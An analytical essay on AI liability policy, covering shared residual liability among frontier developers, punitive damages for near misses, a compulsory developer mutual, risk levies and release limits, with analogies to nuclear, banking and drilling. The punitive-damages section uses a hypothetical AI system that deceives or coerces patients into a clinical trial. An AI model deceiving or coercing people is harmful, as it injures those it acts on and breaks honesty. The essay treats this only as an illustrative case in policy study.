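Risk rose most clearly when firms could still choose how much risk to take and careful firms paid as much for coverage as reckless ones. In Texas, risk fell when drillers had to buy their own coverage at prices that reflected their records. Old aircraft are an exception because their makers could no longer change them.

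### Six conditions that limit the damage

Protection seems to have done least harm to caution under six conditions:

- The protected party keeps a large stake. The owner of Three Mile Island still had a ruined reactor on its hands, despite the cap on what it owed the neighbours. Insolvent American thrifts had nothing left to lose, and many gambled.
- The price follows the risk. Texas drillers with bad records paid more or left the business. When the US government still covered large reactors, it charged a fee based only on each plant's maximum power. As Trout points out, that gave an operator no reason to be careful about anything except the size of the reactor it built.
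- Someone inspects. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants and uses the results to set premiums. Cyber insurers mostly relied on questionnaires, so they often couldn't tell careful customers from careless ones.
- Rivals share the bill. Reactor owners must pay for one another's accidents, and they inspect one another's plants. Taxpayers paid for most of the thrifts' losses, so healthy thrifts had less reason to expose reckless ones.
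- Rules limit the risky activity directly. Unlimited deposit guarantees had no detectable effect on systemic risk before the 2008 crisis in countries with powerful bank supervisors. Congress did the reverse with the thrifts, letting them make a wider range of investments while keeping them insured.
- Protection lapses for recklessness. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders got no rescue, whereas German governments rescued Landesbanken that had made large bets on long-term securities.

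The last condition has the least support, because owners with little invested have little to lose, and Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders didn't stop the bank from taking the risk. Ten cases also can't show how much each condition contributes to caution. Nuclear power meets most of the conditions, but nobody has measured whether the liability cap made operators less careful.

Making companies pay for one another's failures preserves caution only in some industries. Insured American banks did this in the 1910s, but there were thousands of them, and the strongest could leave by switching to a national charter. Reactor owners are few and can't leave the shared fund while they run a large reactor. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete far more fiercely than electricity companies do.

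A large stake may not make a company careful if it expects to lose the stake for some reason other than an accident. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm can go bankrupt from an accident or from poor sales. If poor sales are the greater danger, the firm takes even less care than one would expect from its inability to pay for an accident. An AI start-up losing money to keep up with its rivals may well behave this way.

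### Making rivals pay the excess

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer can't fully pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He models this on state insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor.

Suppose five developers each own $50 billion, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of causing $200 billion of damage. After a catastrophe, the responsible developer pays $50 billion and the other four pay $37.5 billion each. A safeguard costing $40 million a year would halve one developer's risk and prevent an average of $100 million of damage a year.

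| When rivals start to pay | Developer's own saving from the safeguard | Rivals' combined saving |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $25 million | Nothing |
| After the developer has lost everything | $25 million | $75 million |
| After the developer has paid $10 billion | $5 million | $95 million |

Under any of these rules, the developer won't buy the safeguard out of self-interest alone. If rivals pay only after the developer has lost everything, its incentive stays the same, but the rivals gain a reason to help pay for the safeguard or press the developer to buy it. They would also benefit from sharing their safety research with the developer.

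Friedman generally prefers this rule, but he suggests exceptions for a developer whose survival might benefit everyone, for example because it is close to a safety breakthrough. These exceptions would be risky because most frontier developers could make such a claim and would then have less to lose. He would limit the moral hazard by treating the rivals' money as a loan and denying government grants and legal safe harbours to a developer that caused a catastrophe. That developer would lose some of its protection, but it might never repay the loan if it were near bankruptcy.

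Riskier developers would owe a larger share. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) compares this with the FDIC's formula for bank premiums and suggests estimating risk from computing power and revenue. These measure a developer's size better than its caution, so a large developer that tested thoroughly could owe more than a small one that hardly tested. This would repeat the mistake of charging nuclear reactors by their power.

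The most serious problem is that rivals would have a reason to make a developer careful but couldn't enter its offices, read its test results or stop a release. Friedman expects developers to agree on audits and safety practices, and suggests an antitrust exemption to allow such agreements. But a company in a close race may refuse to show its work to competitors, so the law would probably have to require inspections as well as shared payments.

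Friedman also acknowledges that his scheme depends on courts finding developers liable. If courts rarely do, rivals will have little to fear from one another's accidents.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks when a smaller accident reveals them. He would base punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, on the catastrophe that might have happened.

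*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial that deceives or coerces patients into joining. Some fall ill and sue. If releasing the system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the value of human extinction, shared among the people harmed in related incidents. Each victim's share, S, would be

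S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for.
- CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total loss for which the developer could expect to pay.
- EP measures how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
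- EA is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

Suppose N is $1.6 billion, from a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe. The system does $10 million of harm by deceiving patients, with an EP of 1, and another $10 million through billing errors, with an EP of 0.2, so EA is 0.6. The deceived patients would receive about $1.33 billion in punitive damages and the billing-error victims about $0.27 billion. The developer would therefore have much more reason to prevent deception than billing errors, even though the two did equal harm.

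This works only if near misses are common. Weil says courts could calculate CT by adding up the harm the system actually did. But a catastrophic risk may never produce a smaller accident, in which case the developer would pay nothing. To make the average payment equal $1.6 billion, courts would have to award more when near misses are less likely. The table shows the result for a developer that owns $12 billion, ignoring ordinary damages.

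| Chance of a near miss | Punitive award needed | Average payment the developer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 20% | $8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 10% | $16 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 1% | $160 billion | $0.12 billion |

When near misses are rare, the award soon exceeds what the developer owns, so the problem Weil (2024) set out to solve returns. In *The limits of liability*, Weil accepts that his scheme can't deal with catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

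A developer could also concentrate on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits. The formula partly guards against this, because reducing CT leaves the total punitive damages unchanged unless the small accidents disappear. But a developer could still hide the accidents, since a company facing a $1.6 billion award over $20 million of harm would have a strong reason to settle quietly with the victims. Regulators might then miss the warning.

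American law would have to change as well. Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that no court has based them on harm that didn't happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. Trout doubts that juries could estimate such risks consistently, and suspects developers would see good lawyers as a safer investment than better precautions.

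Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College notice (2026) for one of his talks. An insurer would then have to judge the danger before a release, even if there had been no warning.

### A mutual that developers must join

A mutual insurer that developers had to join would spread losses among them and add the inspections that Friedman's scheme lacks. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, call an industry mutual a promising way to cover catastrophic risks, though they don't propose compulsory membership. Frontier developers would own the mutual and run it as a nonprofit. It would work with ordinary insurers, which couldn't supply most of the money themselves. Friedman suggests offering basic cover to developers that meet minimum standards and more cover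 to those that take further precautions.

A mutual might have a financial reason to keep those standards low. Courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Suppose a new test would cost each of five developers $10 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm. If nobody runs the test, a court may decide that skipping it isn't careless, in which case the mutual pays nothing. But if the mutual makes the test standard practice, it must pay whenever a member skips it and causes harm.

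Under strict liability, where victims don't have to prove carelessness, the mutual would pay for the harm either way, so it would want every member to run the test. Strict liability therefore matters even more with one insurer than with several. Trout identifies this problem but thinks a mutual might still raise standards in practice if that made its losses more predictable.

Government cover for losses beyond the mutual's funds could make developers less careful, depending on its terms. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that state-supported compensation can let developers keep the profits while the public bears the losses. Trout and colleagues reply that a government can't credibly promise to withhold help after a disaster. They would rather it commit to help in advance, in return for premiums and security measures. The government could also give the mutual summary scores, which no private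 inspector could produce, from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

### A levy to pay for public defences

A levy could make developers pay for some of the defences their releases make necessary. It would work even when nobody could prove which model an attacker had used, but its effect on decisions to release a model depends on what triggers the payment.

In the earlier example, a release earned the developer an extra $0.4 billion and made potential victims spend $0.7 billion on defences. If the developer owed $0.7 billion only when it released the model, it would hold the model back. If it owed the same sum every year whether or not it released the model, the levy would pay for the defences without affecting its decision to release.

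Trout proposes a compulsory fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing. The fee could discourage a company from training a dangerous model, but it wouldn't discourage the company from releasing a model it had already trained, because the fee would already be paid. A second charge on public release would give the company a reason not to release it.

The fee would depend on surveys asking experts how likely various disasters are. To encourage honesty, the government would pay respondents more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. Developers would take part too, but the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, so the developer would gain nothing by playing down the risk.

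Trout would spend the money mainly on safety research, but the same fee could also pay for public defences. The government would add more to projects that several developers supported. Under the usual formula for such schemes, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while a project that received $4 million from a single developer would get no government money. This would favour research that helps the whole industry, though developers could exploit it by agreeing to support one another's projects.

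Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. This is the hardest objection to answer. Trout's survey rewards answers for being unexpectedly popular, so it can't correct a mistake that most experts share. If the government instead taxed companies by revenue, the tax would resemble the fixed tax per barrel that provides most of the income for the American oil spill fund. Trout expects funds like that to produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, because careful companies pay the same rate as reckless ones.

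A crude levy may still be worth having, because it would pay for defences that potential victims now have to buy themselves. It shouldn't replace other reasons to be careful, though. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, a 2019 paper on guarantee funds for AI harm, also proposes that the AI industry pay rather than the public, with riskier companies contributing more.

### Release limits that don't follow the defence budget

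Any of these schemes could make releases safer without stopping developers from releasing more dangerous models. Under a direct limit, as under the ceiling on capability in Trammell's model, further defences would reduce risk instead of allowing a stronger release. This holds only if the limit does not rise automatically when a government spends more on defence.

Suppose a regulator allows releases with up to $1 billion of expected harm. The government doubles its spending on defence, but this reduces the harm from any model by only 20 per cent.

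| How the regulator responds | Most dangerous model it allows, measured by harm under the old defences | Expected harm under the new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old limit | $1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Doubles the limit because spending has doubled | $2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Waits for tests, then allows for a 20% improvement | $1.25 billion | $1 billion |

If the regulator simply follows the budget, better defences lead to twice the harm that keeping the old limit would. If it waits for test results, developers can use the improvement to release more, and the expected harm returns to its original level. The regulator could let them use only half the improvement, so that potential victims also benefit.

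The case against a fixed limit is that it would hold back useful models even when defences had made them safe. It might also stop covering dangerous ones because, as Friedman notes, a rule based on a model's size can soon miss smaller models that have become just as capable. Strict rules in one country may also push development elsewhere, a problem that Weil expects with most domestic regulation of AI.

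Regular reviews would reduce these drawbacks, provided the old limit stayed in force until the regulator had tested the defences and approved a change. If the limit lapsed whenever a review was late, developers would benefit from delaying the review.

### Where the comparison with other industries breaks down

Most of the evidence comes from industries where somebody could add up the losses. A bank's loss is a sum of money, and its lenders usually learn about it within a few years. An oil leak comes from a particular well. A hospital, however, may never find out that a criminal used AI to write the software that shut down its computers.

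Weil and Arnold expect that victims will generally be able to trace AI harms to particular systems. That seems plausible when a company's own AI agent causes the accident, but less so when an attacker uses a model whose weights are public. Weil himself thinks victims are unlikely to win claims over election interference, or over harm from a developer speeding up the race by publishing details that help its rivals catch up.

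Insurers will also struggle to reward careful developers if harm appears long after a release, because they can't base prices on claims that arrive after the technology has changed. American workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed.

Market discipline also protects victims less when they have no contract with the developer. Weil and Arnold would let developers and their customers divide liability by contract, except for harm to outsiders, who have no say in the contract.

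The damage could also exceed any fund. In the example of Friedman's scheme, the five developers together own $250 billion, less than 2 per cent of the $16 trillion cost of a pandemic. Someone replying to comments on Weil's post estimates that making several parties jointly liable would raise the largest harm they could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

Victims' claims also wouldn't cover the whole cost. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of 11 September cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which lost lives and property made up only about $56 billion. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers spending less, and courts would rarely make a developer pay for that kind of loss.

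Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once a company expects to be bankrupt, additional harm no longer affects its finances. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, there would be no one left to compensate and no court to order payment, so even a government's promise to pay would be worthless.

Developers' staff would die in a human extinction event too, so they already have a very strong personal reason to prevent one. Whether they act on that reason depends on how likely they think extinction is and whether they believe a rival would take the same risk anyway. A liability cap would hardly change either belief, so adding or removing one would probably not affect how careful they are about extinction. Inspections and release limits could still prevent a dangerous release, because they take effect before anyone is harmed.
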